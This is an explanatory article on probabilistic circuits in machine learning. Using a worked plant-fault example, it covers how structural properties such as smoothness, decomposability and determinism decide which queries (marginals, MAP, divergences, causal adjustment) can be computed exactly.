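# Probabilistic circuits: exact inference, and what it offers for interpretability and verification

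## What a probabilistic circuit is

A probabilistic circuit is a probabilistic model used in machine learning. It combines simple probability distributions through weighted sums and products into a network that computes the probability of any combination of values for a set of variables. Unlike most other probabilistic models, it has a few restrictions on how its parts may connect. When a circuit obeys these restrictions, a computer can also calculate many other probabilities exactly, in time proportional to the size of the network.

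Researchers have built such models under various names since the early 2000s, and the shared name "probabilistic circuit" dates from around 2020. Many of them think exact calculation is a better basis for trustworthy AI than neural networks, since most neural models can only approximate the relevant probabilities. Sceptics reply that the restrictions on circuits limit too severely what they can model, and that a large circuit learned from data is no easier to interpret than a large neural network.

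### Joint distributions and queries

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables, or a density if the variables are continuous. For example, an industrial plant might be described by three yes-or-no variables: F (there is a fault), A (the alarm sounds) and S (the plant shuts down). Their joint distribution is a table with eight rows, one for each combination of values.

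| F | A | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09405 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00095 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00400 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00018 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01782 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00882 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87318 |

A query is a question about a distribution, such as "How likely is a shutdown?" To answer it, we add up the four rows in which S=1, which gives 0.10405. This is a marginal, the probability of a partial assignment, computed by summing over all values of the unassigned variables. The answer to "Given a shutdown, how likely is a fault?" is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two marginals. The two rows with F=1 and S=1 add up to 0.09505, and dividing that by 0.10405 gives about 0.9135.

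Adding up rows works for any table, but it becomes impractical after a few dozen variables. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020), imagine a commuter in Los Angeles whose navigation software holds a joint distribution over the weather, the time of day and a traffic-jam variable for each street. To find the probability that it is raining and Westwood Boulevard is jammed, the software has to integrate over the time of day and sum over every pattern of jams on the other streets. With fifty streets, there are 2⁴⁹ patterns, or about 563 trillion. Missing data leads to the same kind of sum. Peharz, in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), describes doctors who want to infer blood flow in a patient's brain from twenty EEG measurements, two of which are missing because the sensors dropped out. The correct prediction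 averages over all the values those two could have taken.

In practice nobody writes the table out. A Bayesian network, the classic compact description, has an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. It also has a small table for each variable, which lists that variable's probabilities given the values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete assignment is then easy to compute by multiplying the matching entries, one from each small table.

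Choi and colleagues list computing marginals in Bayesian networks as a #P-complete problem, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. To see the connection, suppose a formula has n yes-or-no variables. We can build a Bayesian network that represents each variable as a fair coin flip, with further nodes that compute the parts of the formula and a last node Y that equals 1 exactly when the whole formula is true. The network is about the same size as the formula, and P(Y=1) is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A fast general method for marginals would therefore also count solutions fast, and no known method does that in polynomial time.

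Approximate inference is also hard in general. If we could estimate P(Y=1) with a guaranteed relative error, we could distinguish zero from a positive number and so decide whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a short survey page from CNRS, traces the hardness of exact inference to Cooper in 1990 and that of approximate inference to Dagum and Luby in 1993.

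These are worst-case results, and exact inference is feasible in many useful networks. As Peharz notes, the computation it requires grows exponentially with a network's treewidth, a measure of how far its graph departs from a tree, so inference is easy in a chain even with thousands of variables. But a Bayesian network built to fit a domain is not guaranteed to be one of the easy cases. For this reason, researchers call a model tractable only relative to a query, meaning that a program can compute the answer exactly in time polynomial in the size of the model. Bayesian networks are tractable for complete assignments but, as a class, not for marginals.

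### Nodes, scope and two rules

Each node in a probabilistic circuit stands for a step of arithmetic, and the edges fix the order of the steps, so the model is itself a procedure for computing probabilities. In a Bayesian network, nodes stand for variables and arrows for dependences, so computing probabilities requires a separate algorithm.

The circuit is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its edges have a direction and never form a loop. It has three kinds of nodes. An input node holds a simple distribution over one or a few variables, such as a biased coin or a Gaussian curve. An input node may also be an indicator such as [F=1], which equals 1 if F=1 and 0 otherwise. A product node multiplies its inputs. A sum node multiplies each input by a non-negative weight and adds the results. The last node, the root, gives the probability of the assignment.

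Here is a circuit for the plant. The term s(0.99) is an input node that gives S=1 probability 0.99 and S=0 probability 0.01. Similarly, a(0.02) gives A=1 probability 0.02 and A=0 probability 0.98.

```
root     = 0.1 × fault + 0.9 × no-fault
fault    = [F=1] × inner
inner    = 0.95 × sounded + 0.05 × silent
sounded  = [A=1] × s(0.99)
silent   = [A=0] × s(0.2)
no-fault = [F=0] × a(0.02) × s(0.01)
```

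A fault is present with probability 0.1. If there is a fault, the alarm sounds with probability 0.95. The plant then almost always shuts down if the alarm sounds, and shuts down with probability 0.2 if it stays silent. Without a fault, false alarms and needless shutdowns occur occasionally and independently of each other. For the table row F=1, A=0, S=1, the node "sounded" is 0 and "silent" is 0.2, so "inner" is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. This makes "fault" 0.01, and "no-fault" is 0, so the root is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which matches the table.

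To make marginals easy to compute, a circuit must also follow two rules about the scopes of its nodes. A node's scope is the set of variables it depends on. An input node's scope is the set of variables in its distribution, and a sum or product node's scope is the union of its inputs' scopes.

A circuit is smooth if the inputs of every sum node have the same scope. It is decomposable if the inputs of every product node have disjoint scopes, meaning that no two inputs share a variable. The plant circuit is smooth because the inputs of one sum, "sounded" and "silent", both have the scope {A, S}, and the inputs of the other, "fault" and "no-fault", both have the scope {F, A, S}. It is also decomposable. The product "fault" multiplies an input with scope {F} by one with scope {A, S}, and the inputs of the other three products also have no variables in common.

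### Why one pass is enough

Suppose we want to sum some variables z out of a node and keep the others, y. If the node is a sum with two inputs, then

Σ_z [w₁N₁(y, z) + w₂N₂(y, z)] = w₁ Σ_z N₁(y, z) + w₂ Σ_z N₂(y, z).

This only changes the order of additions. Each input is summed over z first, and the node then adds the results with the same weights.

If the node is a product, decomposability tells us that z splits into a part z₁ that occurs only in the first input and a part z₂ that occurs only in the second, and y splits in the same way. While z₁ varies, the second input stays constant and comes out of the sum as a common factor:

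Σ_z₁ Σ_z₂ N₁(y₁, z₁) N₂(y₂, z₂) = [Σ_z₁ N₁(y₁, z₁)] × [Σ_z₂ N₂(y₂, z₂)].

This step accounts for most of the reduction in computation. If z₁ and z₂ can each take a thousand combinations of values, the left side has a million terms, and the right side has two sums of a thousand terms each. The same step applies within each input, and so on down to the input nodes, where the sums cover only one variable or a few. The same argument holds for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums.

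At an input node, the sum is 1, because it runs over all the values of a single variable's distribution. To compute a marginal, we evaluate the input nodes for the known variables at their observed values, set the outputs of the input nodes for the variables we want to sum out to 1, and evaluate the circuit once from the inputs to the root. The same method works for ranges of values. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an input node with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 outputs about 0.84 for the event that X is below 1.1, and the rest of the circuit is evaluated as before.

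Evaluating a circuit takes one operation per edge. Leland and Choi (2025) note in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that marginal inference is #P-hard in general, but linear in the size of the circuit for circuits with the right structure. Both are true because some distributions with a short description as a Bayesian network can only be represented by enormous circuits, for which even a linear pass is impractical. Peharz, one of the field's advocates, acknowledges this limit and says that circuits offer no free lunch.

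The single pass can return the wrong total when a circuit breaks one of the rules. Suppose a product breaks decomposability because its two inputs both depend on S, and each input assigns 0.5 to each value of S. The product is 0.25 for S=1 and 0.25 for S=0, so the true total is 0.5. The pass sums each input separately, gets 1 for each, and multiplies them to return 1. Now suppose the circuit breaks smoothness because the "silent" node has lost its distribution for S and become [A=0]. A true sum over S includes that branch twice, once for each value of S, but the pass includes it only once, so its total is too small.

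Choi and colleagues also prove the converse. If a circuit structure gives correct marginals in one pass for every choice of weights and input distributions, then it must be smooth and decomposable. (The theorem is about this one method. Some other fast routine might still exist for a particular circuit that breaks the rules.)

Smoothness is easier to satisfy than decomposability. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property", since for discrete variables a program can restore it with little computation. In the broken example, multiplying [A=0] by [S=0] + [S=1] would put the missing variable back without changing any probability, because the sum is 1 for either value of S. Decomposability has no such easy fix, and exact inference depends mostly on it.

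### The plant, node by node

To compute the probability of a shutdown, we evaluate the three inputs for S at S=1 and set every input for F and A to 1, including both indicators for each variable. We then evaluate the circuit upwards.

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sounded | 1 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| silent | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| inner | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.9505 |
| fault | 1 × 0.9505 | 0.9505 |
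| no-fault | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| root | 0.1 × 0.9505 + 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.10405 |

The result matches the sum of the four rows. The circuit saves no work on a table this small, but the number of steps depends on the graph's thirteen edges and would be the same for any other marginal.

To find the probability of a fault given a shutdown, we run the pass again with F=1 as well as S=1. Now [F=0] is 0, so "no-fault" is 0 and the root is 0.1 × 0.9505 = 0.09505. Dividing by P(S=1) = 0.10405 gives P(F=1 | S=1) = 0.9135. Seeing the shutdown raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to more than 0.9, mainly because needless shutdowns are rare.

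Two passes per question already take little computation, but partial derivatives can reduce the work further. Darwiche (2013) showed in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the partial derivatives of such a network are probabilities. With the evidence S=1 in place, the derivative of the root with respect to the indicator [F=1] equals P(F=1, S=1). A program can compute all these derivatives in a single pass down from the root. It starts with a derivative of 1 at the root, multiplies by the edge weight when it moves from a sum node to an input, and multiplies by the values of the other inputs when it moves from a product node to an input. If several paths lead to the same indicator, the program adds their products.

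For the fault, the path runs through the weight 0.1 and past "inner", which has the value 0.9505, again giving 0.09505. The alarm occurs in two places. The path through "sounded" gives 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.09405, and the path through a(0.02), short for 0.02 × [A=1] + 0.98 × [A=0], gives 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00018. Their sum is 0.09423, so P(A=1 | S=1) is 0.09423 / 0.10405, or about 0.906. One upward and one downward pass therefore give the updated probability of every variable in the circuit.

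Peharz also describes how to build a new circuit for the distribution after the evidence. It has the same shape as the old one, but Bayes' rule updates the weights at each sum node: the old weights are multiplied by the values that the evidence gave to the corresponding inputs, then rescaled to add up to 1. In the plant, after a shutdown, the root's weights change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9135 and 0.0865, and the weights of "inner" change from 0.95 and 0.05 to about 0.9895 and 0.0105. The new circuit represents a full joint distribution over F and A, which can be queried further.

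All these answers are exact for the distribution that the circuit represents, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. If the figure of 0.02 for false alarms is wrong, the circuit's answers can be wrong about the real plant.

### Mixtures of independent parts

Each node in the same graph can also be read as a probability distribution, which helps with larger circuits. Suppose the weights at each sum node add up to 1 and every input is a proper distribution. Peharz proves, working from the inputs to the root, that every node is then a proper distribution over its own scope. A product node joins distributions over separate variables and treats them as independent. A sum node is a mixture, a weighted average of several distributions over the same variables. The weights of any smooth and decomposable circuit can be rescaled to add up to 1 at each sum node, in one sweep, without changing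 the distribution or the graph.

A mixture can be read as a random choice among its inputs. To draw a sample from the plant circuit, a sampler starts at the root and goes to "fault" with probability 0.1 or to "no-fault" with probability 0.9. In "fault", it chooses between "sounded" and "silent" in the same way. At a product node it follows all the inputs, and at an input node it draws a value. Each sum node thus corresponds to a latent variable, an unobserved variable whose value indicates which input the data came from. In the plant circuit these choices have obvious names, because indicators tie one of them to F and, under a fault, the other to A. But the definition also allows a sum node to choose among alternatives that correspond to no named variable.

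Each product node treats its inputs as independent, but the circuit as a whole can represent dependent variables. A and S are independent when there is no fault, but strongly dependent over the whole distribution. P(A=1) is 0.113 and P(S=1) is 0.10405, so if they were independent, an alarm and a shutdown would occur together with probability of about 0.012. The actual probability is 0.094, eight times as high. The dependence comes from the sum nodes, which average over the fault and no-fault cases. Both events are likely under a fault and unlikely without one, so each is evidence for the other. A Bayesian network's arrows also cannot show that A and S are independent when F=0 but not when F=1. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) calls such cases context-specific independences and notes that they allow a much more compact circuit.

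Flattening the plant circuit gives a single mixture with three components: fault with alarm (weight 0.095), fault without alarm (0.005) and no fault (0.9). For larger circuits, the flat version can be much larger than the circuit itself. Choi and colleagues show a circuit over four variables with nine sum nodes that unrolls into 32 components, and a product of twenty separate two-way sums unrolls into more than a million. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2012) describes its networks as a compact way to specify a mixture with exponentially many components, in which larger components reuse smaller ones.

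### Where the name comes from

Models with fast exact inference are much older than the term "probabilistic circuit". Choi and colleagues point to the hidden Markov model, the Kalman filter and the Chow-Liu algorithm for learning tree-shaped distributions, all from the 1960s. These early models were quite limited in the distributions they could represent.

The circuits themselves begin with Darwiche, whose work on the subject appeared in a journal in 2003 (2013 is the date of the online copy of an earlier version). The starting point was a Bayesian network that somebody already had. Darwiche wrote its distribution as a polynomial with one term for every complete assignment. For two variables X and Y, using x for [X=1], x̄ for [X=0] and likewise for Y, the paper's small example comes to

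0.03xy + 0.27xȳ + 0.56x̄y + 0.14x̄ȳ.

Setting indicators to 1 or 0 picks out the terms that fit the evidence. The number of terms doubles with every further variable, but the distributive law lets us factor them:

0.3x(0.1y + 0.9ȳ) + 0.7x̄(0.8y + 0.2ȳ).

Factoring gains nothing with two variables, but with a long chain of them, the factored form grows by only a fixed amount for each new variable if it stores and reuses intermediate results. Such a factored polynomial, drawn as a graph, is an arithmetic circuit. Darwiche gave an algorithm that compiles a Bayesian network into an arithmetic circuit in time linear in the number of variables and exponential in the width of the order in which it eliminates them.

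In 2011, Poon and Domingos proposed skipping the Bayesian network and learning from data a model that is already in an efficiently computable form, which they called a sum-product network. They used "complete" to mean smooth, and they required only "consistency" instead of decomposability. Consistency lets the inputs of a product share a variable as long as no input contains an indicator that contradicts an indicator in another. They also allowed weights that do not add up to 1. Peharz later showed that unnormalised weights add no modelling power, and that any smooth and consistent network has a decomposable equivalent, larger by at most a factor linear in the number of variables.

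More names followed, two of them in 2014 according to the review *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024): probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which place probabilities on a circuit for a logical formula, and cutset networks, which branch on the values of some variables and use a simple tree-shaped distribution for the rest. The tutorial *Probabilistic Circuits* describes these models as an "alphabet soup". Each had its own notation and diagrams, so it was not obvious that a result about one applied to another.

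Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, then all at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed "probabilistic circuit" as the common term in an October 2020 manuscript that they still describe as a work in progress. The term gave existing models a single syntax, in which they differ only by the structural rules they satisfy. Peharz says explicitly that it did not introduce a new class of model. In this vocabulary, a sum-product network is a smooth and decomposable circuit. An arithmetic circuit is essentially one that is also deterministic, a further restriction on the sum nodes that makes some harder queries tractable.

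## How a circuit's structure decides which questions it can answer exactly

Smoothness and decomposability are enough to compute marginals, but not to answer some other queries, such as finding the single most likely state of the plant or the distance between two circuits. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some of these queries have no fast exact method that works on every smooth and decomposable circuit. Whether a query is tractable therefore depends on the circuit's structural properties, and a designer who wants exact answers to more kinds of query has to accept more restrictions on the circuit.

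### The most probable explanation

The most probable explanation is the most likely complete assignment consistent with the evidence. Much of the literature calls this the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") query. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the Los Angeles commuter wants to know which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed on Monday at 9:30. The answer gives the state of every road, and there are again far too many combinations to compare one by one.

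The usual method is called the max-product pass. It goes through the circuit in the same order as the pass for marginals, but each sum node returns the largest of its weighted inputs instead of their total, and each input node for an unobserved variable returns its highest probability. Here is the pass for the plant when we know that it has shut down (S=1):

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
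| sounded | 1 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| silent | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| inner | max(0.95 × 0.99, 0.05 × 0.2) | 0.9405 |
| fault | 1 × 0.9405 | 0.9405 |
| no-fault | 1 × 0.98 × 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| root | max(0.1 × 0.9405, 0.9 × 0.0098) | 0.09405 |

To recover the assignment, we start at the root and, at each sum node, follow the input that supplied the maximum. This path leads to "fault", so F=1, and then to "sounded", so A=1. The most probable explanation of a shutdown is therefore a fault with an alarm. Its joint probability is 0.09405, the largest of the four table rows with S=1. Dividing by P(S=1) = 0.10405 gives a conditional probability of about 0.904.

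The pass is correct here because the plant circuit is deterministic, meaning that for any complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero. The indicators [F=1] and [F=0] guarantee this at the root, and [A=1] and [A=0] guarantee it at "inner". If only one term of a sum is non-zero, the sum equals its largest term. Two maximisations can also trade places, so

max_x Σᵢ wᵢNᵢ(x) = max_x maxᵢ wᵢNᵢ(x) = maxᵢ wᵢ [max_x Nᵢ(x)].

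This means we can maximise each input of a sum node separately and take the largest result. At a product node, decomposability helps as it did for marginals. The inputs share no variables, so maximising each one separately maximises the product.

Without determinism, a max-product pass can fail to find the most likely value. Suppose a variable has two values, a and b, and its distribution is a mixture of three components. One component has weight 0.4 and always produces a. The other two have weight 0.3 each and always produce b. The max-product pass compares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and returns a, although b has probability 0.6. The pass finds the most likely combination of a component and a value, rather than the most likely value.

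In this example we could merge the two components that produce b. But in a larger circuit, components may agree on some assignments and differ on others, and nobody knows an efficient way to keep track of the overlaps. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) proves that the MAP problem is NP-complete even with no evidence and a circuit only two layers high, which is a mixture whose components each treat the variables as independent.

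The proof encodes the well-known hard problem of finding a largest independent set in a graph, where an independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The circuit has one binary variable and one mixture component for each vertex. A vertex's component sets that vertex's variable to 1 and its neighbours' variables to 0, and flips a fair coin for each of the others. The components are weighted so that each one that fits an assignment adds the same amount to that assignment's probability. The most likely assignment therefore fits the most components, and the vertices of those components form a largest independent set.

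For example, take three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. The weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The assignment (1, 0, 1) fits the components for vertices 1 and 3, which contribute 0.4 × 0.5 each, so its probability is 0.4. The assignments (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each have probability 0.2. The most probable explanation is therefore (1, 0, 1), which corresponds to the largest independent set, vertices 1 and 3. The max-product pass computes 0.2 for every component, so its values don't determine which assignment is best.

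Even approximating the most probable assignment is hard. In circuits of height two with m internal nodes, the max-product pass finds an assignment whose probability is within a factor of m − 1 of the best. Conaty and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (m − 1)^ε for any ε below 1, unless P equals NP. For circuits of height three or more, the same is true even of a factor of 2^(s^ε), where s is the size of the input. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) derives a similar bound from a result about tree-shaped Bayesian networks and concludes that a practically useful guarantee is almost impossible.

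These are worst cases, and typical circuits may be easier. Conaty and colleagues also tested an improved algorithm that never does worse than the max-product pass. It often found much better assignments, but the gain was smaller on circuits learned from real data. This might mean that the max-product pass is usually close to optimal on learned circuits, but both methods may also have missed the best assignment.

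Choi and colleagues prove that determinism is also necessary. If a circuit structure lacks it, the max-product pass gives wrong answers for some choice of weights. Decomposability, however, can be relaxed to the consistency condition of Poon and Domingos. Whether marginals or the most probable explanation is the easier query for circuits therefore depends on the function. Under standard assumptions, some functions have a small circuit that supports marginals but no small circuit that supports the most probable explanation, and for others the reverse is true.

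### Marginal MAP

Now suppose the commuter wants the most likely pattern of jams on a Monday, at no particular time. We have to sum over the time of day and then maximise over the jams. This is a marginal MAP query:

max_q Σ_z p(q, z, e),

where q is an assignment to the variables we care about, z covers the variables we sum out, and e is the evidence.

We can do each step separately, but summing out a variable can destroy the determinism that maximisation needs. If we sum F out of the plant circuit, the indicators [F=1] and [F=0] both become 1. Then "fault" and "no-fault" are both non-zero for every combination of A and S, so the root is no longer deterministic. With S=1, the correct value for A=1 is 0.09405 + 0.00018 = 0.09423, but the max-product pass returns 0.09405. It still picks the right alarm state here, but it can pick the wrong one, as in the mixture of a and b.

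Rebuilding the circuit does not help in general. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to produce a deterministic circuit for a marginal, even when the original circuit is deterministic. The problem arises even in a naive Bayes model, which has a class variable and several features that are independent given the class. This model converts into a small circuit that is smooth, decomposable and deterministic, so marginals and the most probable explanation both take linear time to compute. But finding the most likely combination of features with the class summed out is NP-hard.

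Marginal determinism makes marginal MAP tractable for one chosen set of variables at a time. A circuit is marginally deterministic with respect to a set Q if, for any assignment to Q, every sum node whose scope contains a variable from Q has at most one non-zero input. The algorithm for marginal MAP then maximises at those sum nodes and adds as usual at the rest.

The plant circuit has this property for Q = {F}. Fixing F makes one input of the root zero, and "inner" does not depend on F, so it can stay a sum. With S=1, the root takes the larger of the two terms it added in the marginal pass, 0.09505 and 0.009, and returns F=1. The property also holds for {F, A}, but not for {A, S}, because fixing A and S leaves both inputs of the root non-zero.

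A circuit that had this property for every set of variables could represent very few distributions. Suppose a sum node over A and S had to be deterministic with respect to A alone and also with respect to S alone. It might have A=1 and S=1 in one input and A=0 and S=0 in the other, but then an alarm without a shutdown (A=1, S=0) would be impossible. Choi and colleagues show that if a circuit has the property for every set and gives every assignment a positive probability, its variables must all be independent. Designers therefore need to decide in advance which marginal MAP queries to support.

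The same conflict affects mutual information, which measures how much knowing one group of variables reduces uncertainty about another. Wang and Kwiatkowska point out that their method for computing it would need determinism with respect to each group separately, which would force the circuit to rule out some combinations of values. They object that the data may contain those combinations, so a circuit learned under this restriction could be biased.

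### Multiplying two circuits

Other queries involve two functions of the same variables, such as a distribution and a cost, or two alternative models. Most of them require summing the product p(x)q(x) over all x. If p and q are both smooth and decomposable circuits, each is easy to sum on its own, but their product may not be.

Suppose that p splits the plant's variables into {F} and {A, S}, so that p = p₁(F) p₂(A, S), and that q splits them in the same way. Their product is

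[p₁(F) q₁(F)] × [p₂(A, S) q₂(A, S)],

which is decomposable again. Now suppose that q splits the variables differently, as q₁(S) q₂(F, A). The product is p₁(F) p₂(A, S) q₁(S) q₂(F, A). One factor connects A to S and another connects A to F, so we cannot group the factors into two parts with no variables in common.

Two smooth and decomposable circuits are compatible if, whenever a product node in one has the same scope as a product node in the other, both nodes split that scope in the same way. We can regroup products with more than two inputs to make the splits match. A circuit compatible with itself is called structured-decomposable. The plant circuit is an example. Its "fault" node separates F from A and S, and its "no-fault" node does the same when written as [F=0] × (a(0.02) × s(0.01)). Researchers often draw the shared pattern of splits as a tree of variables, or "vtree". A product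 of single-variable functions can be regrouped to fit any such tree, so it is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit.

To multiply compatible circuits, an algorithm starts from the two roots and works through pairs of nodes. It combines two product nodes by multiplying their matching inputs. It combines two sum nodes by multiplying out the brackets:

(Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ) × (Σⱼ vⱼqⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ (pᵢqⱼ).

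The algorithm stores the result for each pair so that it builds each product only once. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) prove that the running time and the size of the new circuit are at most proportional to the size of p times the size of q, where size means the number of edges. The new circuit is compatible with the old ones, so it can be multiplied again. But the sizes can multiply each time, so the nth power of a circuit can be as large as the original circuit's size raised to the power n. This exponential dependence on n is unavoidable unless P equals NP.

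Computing the product of two incompatible circuits as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard, even if both circuits are deterministic and each is structured-decomposable on its own. Two teams could therefore each build a tractable model of the same plant but have no efficient way to compute such a product, because they grouped the variables differently.

### Expectations

With compatible circuits, we can compute the expected value of one circuit under the distribution of another. Suppose that an alarm without a shutdown costs 10 units, a shutdown without an alarm costs 1 unit, and everything else is free. As a circuit, this cost is

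cost = 10 × [A=1][S=0] + 1 × [A=0][S=1].

It does not depend on F, so we can treat it as having a constant factor of 1 for F. That makes it compatible with the plant circuit.

If we only want the expectation, we don't need to write out the product circuit, because we can sum over the variables as we go. Under a fault, the "sounded" branch overlaps only with the first cost term and contributes 0.95 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.095. The "silent" branch overlaps only with the second term and contributes 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The expected cost given a fault is therefore 0.105. Without a fault, it is 10 × 0.02 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.2078. The total is

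0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.2078 = 0.19752.

Computing an expectation exactly requires the function's circuit to be compatible with the distribution's circuit. Neither has to be deterministic, because a product of sums can be multiplied out whether or not the inputs of each sum overlap. Simple expectations such as means and variances need only smoothness and decomposability, because the functions being averaged are compatible with every smooth, decomposable circuit. Peharz describes how to compute the means and covariances of all the variables in a pass through the circuit.

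### Divergences between two distributions

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much a distribution q differs from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q is zero when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. Computing it takes a quotient, a logarithm, a product and a sum, and each operation has its own requirements.

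The logarithm is the difficult part, because the log of a sum does not usually break up into simpler pieces. In a deterministic circuit, each sum has at most one non-zero term, so its log is the log of that term. For the same reason, we can take reciprocals and other powers of the circuit by raising its weights and input distributions to the power we want, without changing its shape. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore tractable if p and q are compatible and both are deterministic, and computing it takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

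Suppose an engineer has a second model of the plant that is identical to the first, except that it puts the false-alarm rate at 0.05 instead of 0.02. For every assignment, the indicators select the same branch in both circuits, so we can compare them branch by branch. Only "no-fault" differs, and it has weight 0.9, so

KL = 0.9 × [0.02 ln(0.02/0.05) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.95)] ≈ 0.0109.

Without determinism, computing the divergence is #P-hard even for compatible circuits. The squared difference, Σ(p(x) − q(x))², contains no logarithm, so compatibility is enough to compute it efficiently. It can therefore be used to compare two compatible, non-deterministic circuits exactly, although it does not measure the same thing as the divergence.

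### Building queries from simple operations

Vergari and colleagues treat a complex query, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as a pipeline of simple operations on circuits: sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials, usually followed by a final summation. For each operation, they work out which properties its inputs need and which its output keeps. We can then work backwards through a pipeline to find which properties the original circuits must have. If every step is tractable, the pipeline is an exact algorithm for the query.

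Before this, researchers had usually derived a separate algorithm for each query and type of model. The new approach gave the first tractable algorithms for several queries, such as Rényi's alpha divergences, which include the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a limiting case. Researchers use the same operations to explain a model's predictions, impose logical constraints and check properties such as fairness.

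The list of operations is also close to complete. A function can pass through a circuit node by node only if it breaks up over sums and over products. Vergari and colleagues show that the only continuous functions that do so are linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials. The exponential is the hardest to handle, because the exponential of a product is neither a sum nor a product of exponentials. Determinism does not help, and they describe finding larger classes of circuits with tractable exponentials as an open problem.

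In tests on circuits learned from 20 public datasets, most of the method's computations took less than a second. The slowest was a Kullback-Leibler divergence on a DNA dataset, which took about 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than three million edges. An existing program written specifically for that divergence took about 220 seconds on the same dataset, but was up to ten times faster than the general method on smaller circuits. For entropy, the specialised program was faster throughout, taking 0.027 seconds on the DNA dataset compared with 4.4 seconds for the general method.

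The intermediate circuits were also much smaller than the worst-case bound. When both circuits were deterministic, their product was only slightly larger than the larger of the two, because most pairs of branches don't overlap and the algorithm can drop them. But all the circuits in these tests were deterministic and structured-decomposable from the start, so the tests measured speed, not how much these restrictions reduce a model's accuracy.

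### Causal queries

Pipelines with a summation in the middle raise the same problem as marginal MAP. An important case is backdoor adjustment, which estimates what would happen to an outcome Y if we intervened to set X to some value. It uses observed data and adjusts for a suitable set of other variables Z:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z).

Computing the conditional probability p(y | x, z) requires dividing by p(x, z), a marginal of the full distribution. We can take the reciprocal of this marginal efficiently only if its circuit is still deterministic after summing out Y. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that backdoor adjustment is #P-hard even for circuits that are structured-decomposable and deterministic. It becomes tractable if the circuit is also deterministic with respect to X and Z taken together. They designed an architecture that has these properties by construction, so a program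 can learn a circuit suited to a given causal query.

They tested it on samples of 1,000 data points from known Bayesian networks and compared the results with counting frequencies in the data. The circuit was more accurate on the three larger networks. With 202 adjustment variables, for instance, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.098 for counting. It was much worse on the two smallest networks, with errors of 0.269 and 0.180, compared with 0.014 and 0.022 for counting. The adjustment was exact in every case, so the errors came from the learned circuits.

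### Other kinds of addition

The passes for marginals and for the most probable explanation are almost the same, but at the sum nodes the first adds and the second takes the maximum. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) builds on this similarity a general theory that covers any semiring, meaning a pair of operations that behaves enough like addition and multiplication. In particular, multiplication has to distribute over addition. "Or" and "and" are another such pair, and using them gives circuits for logical formulas.

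A smooth and decomposable circuit lets us sum out variables in linear time in any semiring. However, a query that switches from one semiring to another can give a wrong answer. For example, the logical circuit "X or X" is true when X is true, but replacing "or" with ordinary addition gives 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 1. Determinism prevents this double counting. Replacing "or" with the maximum avoids the problem even without determinism, because max(1, 1) = 1.

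This explains why logical and probabilistic circuits require determinism for different queries. A logical circuit must be deterministic to count a formula's solutions, but not to find the most likely solution under independent weights. In a probabilistic circuit, the total probability is easy to compute without determinism, but finding the most probable explanation requires it.

Wang and colleagues also use the theory to correct a mistake in earlier work. That work had stated that determinism, together with a condition on the order in which variables appear, was enough to answer a broad class of two-stage queries efficiently, including marginal MAP. Their counterexample is the formula "(X and Y) or (X and not Y)". If we count the solutions over Y and then take the maximum over X, the correct answer is 2, but the earlier algorithm returns 1 because it maximises where it should add. Wang and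 colleagues prove that answering this class of queries is #P-hard under the earlier conditions, but takes linear time if the circuit is also deterministic with respect to X.

The paper's other main result is a faster way to multiply some circuits. If two circuits have the same shape over the relevant variables, and non-matching inputs of their sum nodes never overlap, then only matching inputs need to be multiplied. Computing the product then takes linear time, even if the circuits are not structured-decomposable. Under suitable conditions, this reduces the time for backdoor adjustment from quadratic to linear.

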